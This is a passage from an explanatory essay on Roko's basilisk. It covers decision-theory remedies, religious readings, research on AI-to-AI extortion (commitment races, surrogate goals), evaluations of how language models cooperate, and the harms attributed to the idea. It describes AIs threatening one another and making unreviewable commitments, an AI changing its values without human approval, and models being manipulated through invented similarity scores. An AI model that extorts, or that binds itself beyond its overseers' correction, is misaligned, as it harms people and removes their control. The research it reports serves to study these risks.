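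Franklin's work on Pascal helps to explain why the familiar version feels more likely. Franklin reads the wager as starting from the options that a particular person takes seriously. Pascal chose his options for worldly readers in the France of Louis XIV, and the argument had less force for people who took other options seriously. Likewise, the fact that LessWrong readers took Roko's AI seriously in 2010 is evidence about those readers rather than about how likely the AI is.

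Even so, the focal-point reply weakens the many-gods objection somewhat. Fame might slightly affect what people build, or what an AI believes about them, and all such effects are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. A very small difference between the two dangers therefore remains, though nobody knows which is greater. Anyone who dismisses that difference has to explain why a very small chance of an enormous loss should not decide the matter.

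### What the remedies cost

Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this. One, called bounded utility, is to limit how bad any outcome can be. Suppose the limit is equivalent to losing 10,000 years of life. At a net chance of 1 in 1,000,000, even endless torture then counts as an average loss of 0.01 years, or less than four days, so nobody should give up a year to avoid it. The drawback is that extra suffering hardly matters once an outcome is near the limit, so a billion years of torture would count as barely worse than a million. The limit must also be fairly low, since one set at 10⁵⁰ years would leave the wager as strong as before.

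Another remedy is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this would rule out an ordinary reason to vote. In an election with 10 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, depending on how close the race is. If the better party would benefit each of 10 million people by $1,000, a vote with a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election is worth a tenth of a cent to the voter and $10,000 to the population. A person who treated that chance as zero would value the vote at nothing in both cases.

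The answer also depends on how one groups the dangers. Suppose 20 possible AIs each have a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of punishing someone, and at most one of them could do so. The chance that one of them does is 1 in 50,000. A person who ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 would ignore each AI individually but worry about them as a group.

The chance of deciding an election is small, but people can estimate it from past elections. Some writers would therefore keep tiny probabilities that rest on good evidence and heavily discount those that rest on guesswork. This rule gives a sensible answer for both voting and the basilisk, but it is harder to apply to new dangers, which have no track record. In the discussion of Szabo's post, one of the institute's defenders mentioned the activists who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s, before anyone had built one.

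It also matters who chose the size of the threat. In Bostrom's dialogue about Pascal's mugging, as Gwern retells it, the victim puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a quadrillion. The mugger, only after hearing this, offers 100 quadrillion tomorrow for 20 today, which is worth 100 on average at those odds. He would have offered more if the victim had given longer odds. The size of the offer is therefore no evidence that he can pay, and a victim who notices this should trust him less as the offer grows.

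Someone applying the rule to the basilisk might give a threat of 1,000 years of torture a chance of 1 in 100,000, and divide that chance by ten each time the threatened torture becomes ten times as long. The average loss is then 0.01 years, however long the torture. Lowering the chance in this way seems fair to Roko's story. He wrote of "a living hell" without saying how long it would last, and later versions made the torture eternal, although nobody had learned anything more about the AI.

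But nobody has shown that a rational person's estimates must always fall this quickly. If they did, someone whose decision really affected 10⁵⁰ lives would initially put the chance of this at around 1 in 10⁵⁰, and hardly any evidence could then persuade them that it was true.

*[Stub] Extortion and Pascal's wager*, a short LessWrong post, suggests responding to a god who offers heaven and ignoring one who threatens hell, however large the reward or punishment. The post concedes that hell might simply be a fact about the universe, in which case refusing to be blackmailed would not help. The rule suits the basilisk better than it suits Pascal's God, because Roko's AI would punish people only to influence them.

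*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows that no general theory avoids all of these costs. In rough outline, a person starts with a ticket that guarantees one extra year of happy life. They are offered a swap for a ticket that is a thousandth less likely to win but has a prize ten times as long. That seems a good exchange, and so does each further exchange on the same terms. After 10,000 exchanges, the prize is 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 22,000. A person who accepts every exchange has given up a certain year of life and will very probably get nothing. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a vastly larger prize because of a minute extra risk, or else deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

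It is therefore hard to persuade someone to reject the wager if they put no limit on how bad a loss can be and ignore no probability, however small. But such a person would have no special reason to help Roko's AI, and might not end up doing so. They would have to compare it with every other story about enormous rewards and punishments, including those with far more at stake, and change their plans whenever somebody thought of a bigger one.

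These remedies do little for someone who thinks the danger is fairly likely. The worried reader on LessWrong suggested that the chance might be 1%, and said that even this was too high to ignore. That is reasonable if the estimate is right. Such a reader needs reasons to lower the estimate. The best one is that nobody today knows what the AI would really do, so the reader's fear cannot come from its real policy.

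### The basilisk as implicit religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler was also interested in the resemblance to Pascal. She wrote *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* for *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (2017), a special issue of the journal *Implicit Religion* that she edited. Her sources include the deleted post, Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 and 2014, press coverage, and Reddit threads in which people tried to defeat the basilisk.

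Singler argues that expectations about a powerful future AI can be a form of implicit religion, meaning religious patterns of thought among people who consider themselves secular. LessWrong is a striking case because its members prized rationality and often defined it in opposition to religion. She said in *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, a science blog article, that this secular community was "adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes". Some forum members had noticed the likeness too, and said they first heard the idea in Sunday school. The rule that the AI punishes only those who knew about it also has a religious parallel. RationalWiki's editors note that many theologians have thought God would spare people who never heard the true religion and condemn those who heard it and rejected it.

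The pattern also appears outside LessWrong. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, studied 181 tweets in which people used that phrase, often as a joke, when a website's recommendations or a taxi app's job assignments had gone their way. She warns against assuming that AI simply fills a gap left by God, because that treats religion as only a response to need.

None of this shows that Roko's argument is wrong, since a prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true. When Singler (2016) announced her research in *dont read this post*, she wrote that her paper would "not debate the logic, or validity" of the thought experiment. The comparison with Pascal counts against the basilisk only where the two arguments share a flaw, such as ignoring rival gods, and then the objection is the flaw itself rather than the resemblance. Nobody can choose whether a god exists, so the resemblance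 is also closer in Singler's summary, where the AI is "hypothetical, but inevitable", than in Roko's post.

The likeness helps explain why the idea attracts and frightens people. In an interview with Farsight, a Danish magazine about the future, Singler called the basilisk an example of the "eternal tormentor" model of AI, and said that a largely Protestant sensibility shapes the image of AI as a god in Europe and North America. Many readers already knew a story about an all-powerful judge who punishes those who were warned and did not act. An AI that punished its helpers would have been no harder to imagine, but it would have reminded fewer people of something they had learned to fear as children.

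## Threats between AI systems: the part researchers kept

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody alive knew enough about a future AI to become its target, but that two AIs with very detailed knowledge of each other might overcome this obstacle if they badly wanted to cooperate. He was thinking of the prisoner's dilemma, but an acausal threat depends on the same kind of knowledge.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong user Raemon, repeats Yudkowsky's account to reassure frightened newcomers. One commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed". Human ignorance no longer protects anyone when both sides are AIs, whether or not the AIs share human values. The commenter doubted that people could solve the underlying philosophical problems soon, so wanted AIs whose competence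 at philosophy keeps up with their other abilities.

A few researchers still study only one part of Roko's scenario, which is what happens when capable AIs can threaten one another or the people whom other AIs act for. Much of this work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group that tries to prevent disastrous conflicts between powerful AIs. In its 2025 fundraiser, the group asked for $400,000 to expand.

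### What changes when both sides are AIs

Unlike Roko's AI, an AI that exists at the same time as its target can make its threat before the target decides. Even an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) therefore has a reason to commit itself to carrying out the threat. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests that it could do this by deploying a subagent that must follow fixed instructions and letting the other side audit those instructions.

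AIs may also know far more about each other than Roko's readers knew about his singleton. In the earlier illustration, the punishing policy lost the AI 0.9 points per person when nobody's choice depended on the policy. The same policy gains the AI 9.1 points if a target can read the AI's code and would help only because the threat is real.

Good values also offer less protection here. The AI making the threat may have any aims, and, as Wei Dai worried in 2010, a target that cares about people can be threatened with harm to them.

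Refusing to give in is still a strong defence, and an AI could make its refusal credible by showing its code. But the threatener can also commit to carrying out its threat, so each side has a reason to commit first.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo named this difficulty in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about, both bullies and cowards. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse, even if the other side created the situation out of malice.

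Between two such agents, whichever commits first can largely dictate what the other does. An agent is second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, even if the other commits later by the clock. An AI that thinks carefully about its rival may therefore discover a commitment it would rather not have known about. This gives both AIs a reason to commit before they have thought for long.

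DiGiovanni describes how this could go wrong. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. The demands total 120%, and neither successor can back down.

Even a commitment to resist bullying can cause a war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both promise to punish bullies severely but define a fair bargain differently, one by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In a simple example, two AIs must divide 10 units of computing power and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all 10 units, but the second can use only 4. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 6 and 4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, or about 7.14 and 2.86. If the first AI insists on 7.14 and the second on 4, their demands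 total 11.14, more than the 10 units available. Each AI is asking only for what it considers fair, but the other regards it as a bully and has promised to punish it.

People rarely fight to the death over bargains, but Kokotajlo argued that AIs might behave differently. He said that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by editing its code, that others could verify this more easily than a human promise, and that some AIs might have little to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He added that he had resolved to be updateless himself when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad he had not been able to commit to anything.

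Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem. In later comments he pointed out that most real agents, human or artificial, do not start out making decisions purely by their consequences. They usually learn some defences against exploitation, such as refusing any deal that looks like extortion. Racing becomes less worthwhile as these agents become more common, since a bully may waste its resources or provoke everyone else into joining forces against it.

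### The demand for six dollars

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. His example was the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 and both get nothing if they cannot agree. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, and the other player demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), and would have done better by asking for $5.

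The same rule works for larger demands. The table uses the exact break-even probabilities, so the real ones would be slightly lower.

| Demand | Chance of agreeing | Demander's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

This is gentler than refusing every unfair demand. If the other player honestly believes that $6 is fair, the two still agree about five times in six. Committing first doesn't help either, because a player who has irrevocably committed to demanding $6 faces the same odds as one who has just thought of it. Yudkowsky said he had invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who understood each other would be stuck with mutual defection. He recommended being equally suspicious of any theory in which whoever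 commits first gets $9.

The policy removes the profit from extortion, but it can deter only demanders who know about it in advance. The discussion under DiGiovanni's agenda includes this objection, in which an agent called Bob might commit to a threat because he expects his target to use some other policy. If he is wrong, he is already committed, and both sides may suffer.

Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not resolve a basic difficulty, and said he had only described properties a solution should have. Kokotajlo accepted that truly rational agents would probably cope, but was not sure the AIs people build would be rational in this sense, at least early on.

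*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a more recent attempt at a solution posted in April 2025, originally argued that an AI could resist this kind of influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw. The revised post makes the more modest claim that the proposal stops a small overlap between two AIs' demands from becoming a disaster.

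### Surrogate goals

Other researchers assume that some threats will happen anyway and try to make them less harmful. An AI can adopt a surrogate goal, which means caring about something harmless in addition to its original aims, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten the harmless thing instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year, and Yudkowsky thought of something similar independently.

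Suppose one AI looks after a forest for a group of people, and a second AI threatens to burn it down unless the first hands over 10 units of computing power. Burning the forest would harm the people as much as losing 100 units, and would take the second AI 2 units of effort. The first AI gives in to such threats 60% of the time, and the second burns the forest the other 40%. On average, the second AI gains 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 units, and the people lose 6 units in computing power and 40 in burned forest, or 46 in total.

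Now the guardian comes to care about a worthless computer file as much as it cares about the forest. Deleting the file takes the extortionist only 1 unit of effort. If the guardian gives in to 60% of threats against the file, the extortionist averages 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 units, slightly more than before, and therefore threatens the file. The people still lose an average of 6 units in payments, but when the guardian refuses, they lose only the worthless file.

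The scheme fails if the guardian cares too little about the file. If it gives in to threats against the file only half the time, the extortionist averages 4.5 units and goes back to threatening the forest. But if the guardian cares too much about the file and gives in 90% of the time, the people pay 9 units on average instead of 6, and extortion becomes more attractive. The extortionist must also be able to see that the new goal is real. The scheme does not protect against an attacker who wants to burn the forest for its own sake.

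DiGiovanni notes that a surrogate goal arguably works only if the AI adopts it before anyone makes other bargaining commitments. An extortionist that has already bound itself to threaten the forest cannot switch to the file. A surrogate goal can also create a problem that insurers face, where customers with good cover become careless. Once refusing does people little harm, they may want their AI to refuse more often or demand more. An extortionist that expects this has no reason to threaten the file instead.

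Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In another kind, the AIs bargain as they would have anyway, but agree that if they end up in conflict, each will propose a less destructive outcome, and they will accept it if the proposals match. For instance, two AIs about to fight over a resource might instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight. Neither method requires the AIs to agree on what is fair. Disagreement about fairness caused the trouble between the AIs with different definitions of bullying.

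In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied how hard it is to determine whether an improvement of this kind exists when it rests on commitments the other side can verify afterwards. They found efficient methods for some versions of the problem, but others are NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

DiGiovanni thinks capable AIs will probably adopt these safeguards without help, but worries that they or their developers could rule them out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult a human. This could also be risky, since an AI might misjudge whether it could consult one.

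According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the group held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make these safeguards more likely. Outside participants stressed the need to clarify the concepts and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and both became part of the agenda.

### Acausal normalcy

Commitment races and surrogate goals usually involve two parties. In "Acausal normalcy" (2023), which *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a two-party model is wrong for agents who cannot communicate. If many distant civilizations can reason about one another, each does better by working out what most of them would accept than by striking separate bargains. He expected this to produce broad norms, such as getting someone's consent before crossing a boundary, and compared the process to moral philosophy.

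Critch also rejected the idea that these agents must simulate one another. If civilization A simulates B, which is simulating A, the simulations never end. Short proofs avoid this. He cites a result called Payor's Lemma, which shows how a norm can support itself without circular reasoning. Let *x* be the statement that everyone keeps the norm, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose everyone will keep the norm if □(□*x* → *x*), that is, if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. The argument then has six steps:

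1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, since its conclusion holds.
2. So if *x* is provable, □*x* → *x* is also provable.
3. If □*x* → *x* is provable, everyone keeps the norm, because that is how they are disposed to act.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □*x* → *x*.
5. Step 4 is itself a proof, so □*x* → *x* is provable.
6. By step 3, everyone keeps the norm.

Critch concluded from his work on acausal trade that it contains no powerful information hazard that survives clear and careful reasoning. He had heard that the topic had harmed some people's mental health, and he blamed the habit of focusing on the worst possible trades.

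His picture makes a lone extortionist less frightening, because it would have to deal with many other agents with an interest in discouraging extortion. The lemma shows that norms can sustain themselves, but it works for any *x*, so those norms could be cruel. One commenter suggested that most of the distant agents might be AIs that other civilizations had created by accident, which would make their norms hard to guess. Another thought that human morality probably reflects human circumstances too much to be a good guide, and that real agents don't reach agreement by searching for proofs because it is too slow.

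Critch did not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he did not offer the norms as a solution to AI safety. His argument is therefore more reassuring about distant, mature civilizations than about the first powerful AIs on Earth, which could make rash commitments before any norms restrained them.

### How current models reason about each other

Researchers can now test how AI systems respond to the kind of knowledge that acausal reasoning requires. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a score for how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. In practice, AIs may well resemble each other closely, since many agents run on the same few models.

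With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the researchers added similarity scores, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the causal decision theorist's reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed the two choices throughout.

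Ten samples are too few to measure a rate like 70% precisely, but a change from never cooperating to always cooperating is too large to be chance. The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice.

The researchers then told five of the models where the scores supposedly came from. They attributed some to tests of moral or scientific reasoning and others to coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a player will act. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the random scores were meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to the others. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate AI agents with invented scores. These models were reacting to a claim about the other player,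 much as Roko's readers reacted to a claim about an AI.

The experiment tested only cooperation, and a model that cooperates with similar models might still make threats or give in to them. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how to look for bargaining behaviour that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. He expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes cases and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

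Another set of tests measures which decision theory models favour in problems like Newcomb's. As Kundu and colleagues report, Oesterheld and others found in 2025 that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory more, and Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer to almost all of the test questions, so the models may equally be moving toward functional decision theory.

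That ambiguity matters for extortion because the two theories disagree about the researcher who demands $100 million from a share-trading AI. The AI pays under evidential decision theory and refuses under functional decision theory. After excluding questions that mixed in other issues, Emery Cooper reviewed the 17 on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. Cooper thought both theories recommended the same choice in 13 of them. Only two were cases where ordinary evidential reasoning clearly differs from functional and updateless reasoning, which is far too few to tell whether the model would pay.

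## What harm the idea itself has done, 2016 to 2026

The thought that a future AI might punish them for failing to help create it has made some people miserable. Singler wrote in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* that Roko's post caused "uproar and anxiety" on LessWrong in 2010. Until the first real count in 2016, the evidence of this was anecdotal: the nightmares Roko mentioned, some distressed comments, and the letters that frightened readers sent to RationalWiki.

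### The 2016 survey

The LessWrong Diaspora Survey was an online questionnaire for readers of the forum and of the blogs many of its members had moved to. It had 3,083 respondents, though far fewer answered every question. The organiser gave the basilisk a whole section because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation. Of the 2,077 people who answered that section's first question, 1,521 knew what the thought experiment was.

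Of the 1,606 people who answered whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the idea, 142 (8.8%) said they had, 189 (11.8%) said they had but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said they had not. The wording covered even a moment's unease, so the answers about the longest time each person had spent worrying are more informative.

| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
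|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week or a month | 17 | 1.1% |
| More than a month | 8 | 0.5% |

Here 804 people admitted to at least a few seconds of worry, although only 331 had reported any anxiety. Presumably most of the others did not count a few seconds of worry as anxiety. The organiser calculated that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that percentage includes the 714 people who had never worried. Without them, the figure is 88%. The other 93 people had worried for a day or longer, including 25 for at least a week and four for years.

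In the survey, 29 people said they were currently worrying about the basilisk, and another 60 said they were but that they worried about everything. They had just answered a series of questions about it, so some of them may not have been worrying before the survey.

Only 75 respondents (5.1%) called Roko's argument correct. Another 339 accepted the argument but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 1,055 rejected it. Even 75 may be too high a count, because pollsters routinely find that a few percent of people will agree to almost anything, and eight of the 75 had already said they did not know what the thought experiment was. Only about half of the 75 thought such ideas were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is odd if they believed that a future AI would torture people for ignoring it.

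The survey also tested the suggestion, quoted in Slate, that belief in the basilisk was a "referendum on autism". Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about the idea, but the difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders and especially obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The basilisk may therefore have given people who already tended to worry something new to worry about. The survey could not show whether anyone had developed a disorder because of it.

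RationalWiki had claimed that the basilisk attracted donations to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Survey respondents who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated, and so were those who had ever worried about it. But those who called it correct gave only $6,601, about 5% of the money respondents reported giving, and they made up about 5% of respondents. The survey's organiser suspected that anyone capable of worrying about the basilisk probably worried about AI in general and gave for that reason. The survey could not separate the two motives, and a single donation invented as a joke could have changed the totals.

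Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not describe everyone who has heard of the basilisk. The bias could run in either direction, since people who found the idea funny may have enjoyed answering questions about it, while people who found it unbearable may have stopped reading LessWrong years before. Few seem to have skipped the section out of fear, since only eight people refused its first question but answered the next section, on depression. The answers also depend on memory, which may be unreliable. In the survey, 323 people said they had read the argument in Roko's post on LessWrong, but Yudkowsky deleted that post within four hours, so some of them must have read a copy.

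The survey is good evidence that lasting worry was rare among committed readers of these sites in 2016. Those readers had usually read the objections along with the argument, while someone who comes across the story in a short video is less likely to have seen them.

### Frightened newcomers

Raemon reported in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that in 2023 LessWrong's moderators were still seeing a new user worried about the basilisk or something like it roughly once a month. The newcomer would post about it, other members would explain why the threat does not work, and the newcomer would then ask about a special case the explanation had not covered.

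One a month is about a dozen people a year. This was a moderator's impression, and it counts only people who were worried enough to write on LessWrong. It doesn't measure how many readers got over the idea on their own.

Raemon doubted that such people could think their way out of the worry, and mostly recommended ordinary things such as sleep, exercise, fresh air, time with friends, and finding something else interesting to think about. Raemon also recommended seeing a therapist and, if the thoughts were persistent and intrusive, asking a psychiatrist whether they had depression or anxiety that needed treatment. Raemon guessed offhand that this would be relevant in more than 30% of cases where the worry had lasted over a month. A commenter added that the therapist would not need to understand acausal trade.

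The most specific advice concerns friends, who may be dismissive or tired of the subject. Raemon wrote a short script in which the worried person asks a friend to take the question seriously for one or two conversations and explains that the goal is to understand it well enough to move on. The limit makes it easier for the friend to agree. Raemon also thought talking in person would be more calming than exchanging messages.

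Raemon admitted to not knowing what helps people who are really worried, and had never seen anyone in that state stop worrying. But Raemon also knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and lived fairly normal lives without fearing extortion. This shows that people can believe in the underlying theory without distress, though these 100 may never have been frightened.

Some readers disliked the advice. One commenter thought the people it was meant for would resent being told to move on without an argument about whether the danger was real. Raemon wondered whether others had voted the post down because it seemed to assume that anyone asking about the subject had an anxiety problem. The complaint is fair, since a person can be anxious about something and also right about it. Raemon thought AI was at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and did not regard fear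 of that as a sign of an anxiety problem.

### Why another answer may not help

A reader who had been thinking about the subject for about ten months replied to Raemon's post. The reader was grateful for it, but had spent several days going through similar pages and felt "somewhat stuck". The reader's main fear had shifted from the original argument to having already thought of some AI or alien in too much detail.

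This fear follows naturally from the reassurance. Yudkowsky and Raemon both told people they were safe because no human can model a future AI closely enough to give it a reason to threaten them. An anxious reader can accept this and then wonder how close a model would have to be. Raemon also argued that worrying about acausal extortion is a waste of time if it is not dangerous, and that thinking about it can only make matters worse if it is. The reasoning is sound, but the second half gives a frightened person reason to think their own thoughts might be the danger. Raemon had included Critch's picture of a whole society of distant agents because it might be calming, but it made the idea "a bit more scary" for this reader.

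The basilisk is unusually well suited to causing this kind of worry. Anyone can invent a new version by changing the AI's motives, and no argument can bring the probability of every version to zero. Roko also wrote that the danger fell mainly on people who had thought about the argument, so people who want to check whether they are safe have to think about it, which is what seemed to put them in danger.

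Psychologists have long recognised a similar cycle in OCD. A doubt makes someone anxious, so they check a lock or ask for reassurance. Because this brings temporary relief, they learn to do it again the next time, and they never find out that the anxiety would have faded anyway. In scrupulosity, a form of OCD concerned with sin or moral failure, a person may confess the same act several times in case they left out a detail, much as the newcomer raises one more special case.

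Repeated checking can also weaken the confidence it is meant to provide. In a 2003 study by the psychologists Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt, ordinary students repeatedly operated and checked a simulated gas stove on a computer. They remembered the last check as accurately as students who had been checking something else, but their memories were less vivid and they trusted those memories less. Someone who repeatedly rereads the case against the basilisk may likewise understand it well and still feel less sure of it than after the first reading.

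The usual psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which patients face the frightening thought and practise not checking or asking for reassurance afterwards. They learn to tolerate a small remaining doubt rather than remove it. Applying this to the basilisk is an inference from research on worries about stoves, locks and sins, but the link with OCD in the 2016 survey makes it a reasonable one. It also suggests that Raemon's limit of one or two conversations was sensible. A clear explanation of why the threat fails is useful to someone who has never heard one, but repeated explanations are more likely to keep the worry going.

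### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The most serious harm anyone has connected with the basilisk is a series of killings. Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate and keen reader of LessWrong, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the people working on AI risk. She later fell out with MIRI and with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. A small circle formed around her, mostly vegan, anarchist and transgender, and lived for a time on boats, then in trucks and trailers. An anonymous critic named them the Zizians, but they don't use the name and deny having a leader.

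In July 2025 the New York Times reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she described becoming convinced that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe.

This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punishes people who did too little to save the world. LaSota's AIs are hostile and punish her for trying to save it. Roko's threat, if it worked, would push a frightened person to donate more to AI safety, while LaSota's would push them to give up. Someone who took both seriously could not escape punishment by obeying either one. The passage is good evidence that LaSota had been afraid of torture by future AIs, but it is not evidence about what the group's other members believed or why anybody died.

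Six people, including two of the group's own associates, have died violently in events that the authorities or the press have linked to the group. In November 2022, attackers stabbed Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, who was suing members of the group for unpaid rent. He survived dozens of stab wounds and, by his own account, shot two of the attackers in self-defence. One of them, Emma Borhanian, died. California prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder, arguing that their attack led to her death. Their trial is due to begin in January 2027.

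On the last day of 2022, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Pennsylvania. Prosecutors charged their daughter, Michelle Zajko, with first-degree murder in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026). ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes her as a member of the Zizians. Prosecutors allege that she took her mother to her childhood playroom and "executed her". No jury has yet considered the accusation.

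In January 2025 somebody stabbed Lind to death, shortly before he was expected to testify about the earlier attack. Prosecutors have charged a 22-year-old data scientist with his murder. Three days after the stabbing, a traffic stop in northern Vermont ended in a shootout that killed the border patrol agent David Maland and a passenger, Ophelia Bauckholt. The driver, Teresa Youngblut, has pleaded not guilty. VTDigger's *Federal authorities bring firearms charge against alleged leader of Zizians* (2025) reports that federal prosecutors allege Michelle Zajko bought the guns Youngblut and Bauckholt had with them.

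Youngblut could face the death penalty if convicted, but the case has moved slowly. In July 2026, the defence told the court there were reasons to doubt the accuracy of the police accounts of the shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). The first hearing in more than a year took place in late September. The judge was concerned about how slowly the two sides were sharing evidence and scheduled another hearing for 23 November (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

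None of the reported charges against LaSota is for a killing. Police in Maryland arrested her in February 2025, and that June a federal grand jury indicted her for possessing firearms while a fugitive. She pleaded not guilty in November 2025. In March 2026, her lawyer asked for an evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial, and the judge agreed to one.

LaSota's preoccupation with the basilisk does not show that the idea caused any of this violence. Lind was murdered, allegedly to stop him from testifying, and the earlier dispute with him was about rent. Maland died after a traffic stop. In the 2016 survey alone, 331 people said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, so such anxiety cannot by itself be what distinguishes the people now facing charges.

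Other influences on the group are at least as plausible. Its members practised a form of sleep deprivation that they believed would strengthen their commitment, and several had broken off contact with old friends. They also took timeless decision theory to require uncompromising resistance to blackmail and other wrongs. Someone who reasons that nobody threatens a person certain to retaliate could persuade themselves to retaliate whatever the consequences. That reasoning fits the behaviour prosecutors describe better than fear of future torture does, but nobody has shown that it explains the killings either.

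Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality and had known LaSota, gave the New York Times a broader explanation that does not depend on Roko's post. She said that people who believe AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody have already gone part of the way towards a doomsday cult.

### Saying thank you to a chatbot

Far more people know the basilisk as a joke about saying "please" to a chatbot so that it will remember one kindly after the machines take over. Future, which publishes TechRadar, asked people in the United States and Britain about this in a survey published in 2025. About two-thirds of the American users said they were polite to AI. Most of them said it was a nice way to behave, but around 12% mentioned the possibility of a robot uprising.

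Some people may have chosen the uprising answer for fun, so the survey doesn't show that one American user in eight is afraid of a vengeful AI. In April 2025, when someone wondered on social media how much the electricity for these courtesies was costing OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that it was tens of millions of dollars "well spent" and added, "you never know".

The joke about being polite to chatbots in case a later AI takes revenge has a slightly sounder basis than Roko's argument. His requires people to imagine a threat from a machine that has not been built, whereas chatbots already exist, companies may keep records of conversations, and a later AI could read them. That AI would still gain nothing by punishing old rudeness. But Roko's donor was supposed to give up all disposable income, while someone who spends an extra second on politeness 20 times a day uses about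 two hours a year, and may be better mannered with people as a result.

### Whether stories about vengeful AI could teach AI to be vengeful

A newer concern is that the story might affect AI systems themselves. Language models learn by predicting human writing, including a great deal about AI. In March 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that this could produce "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model trained on thousands of accounts of AIs deceiving or attacking people may learn to predict that an AI will behave that way. When developers then train the model to act as an AI assistant, those predictions may shape its behavior. Turner suggested that developers filter out some of this material or add more text about AIs that behave well.

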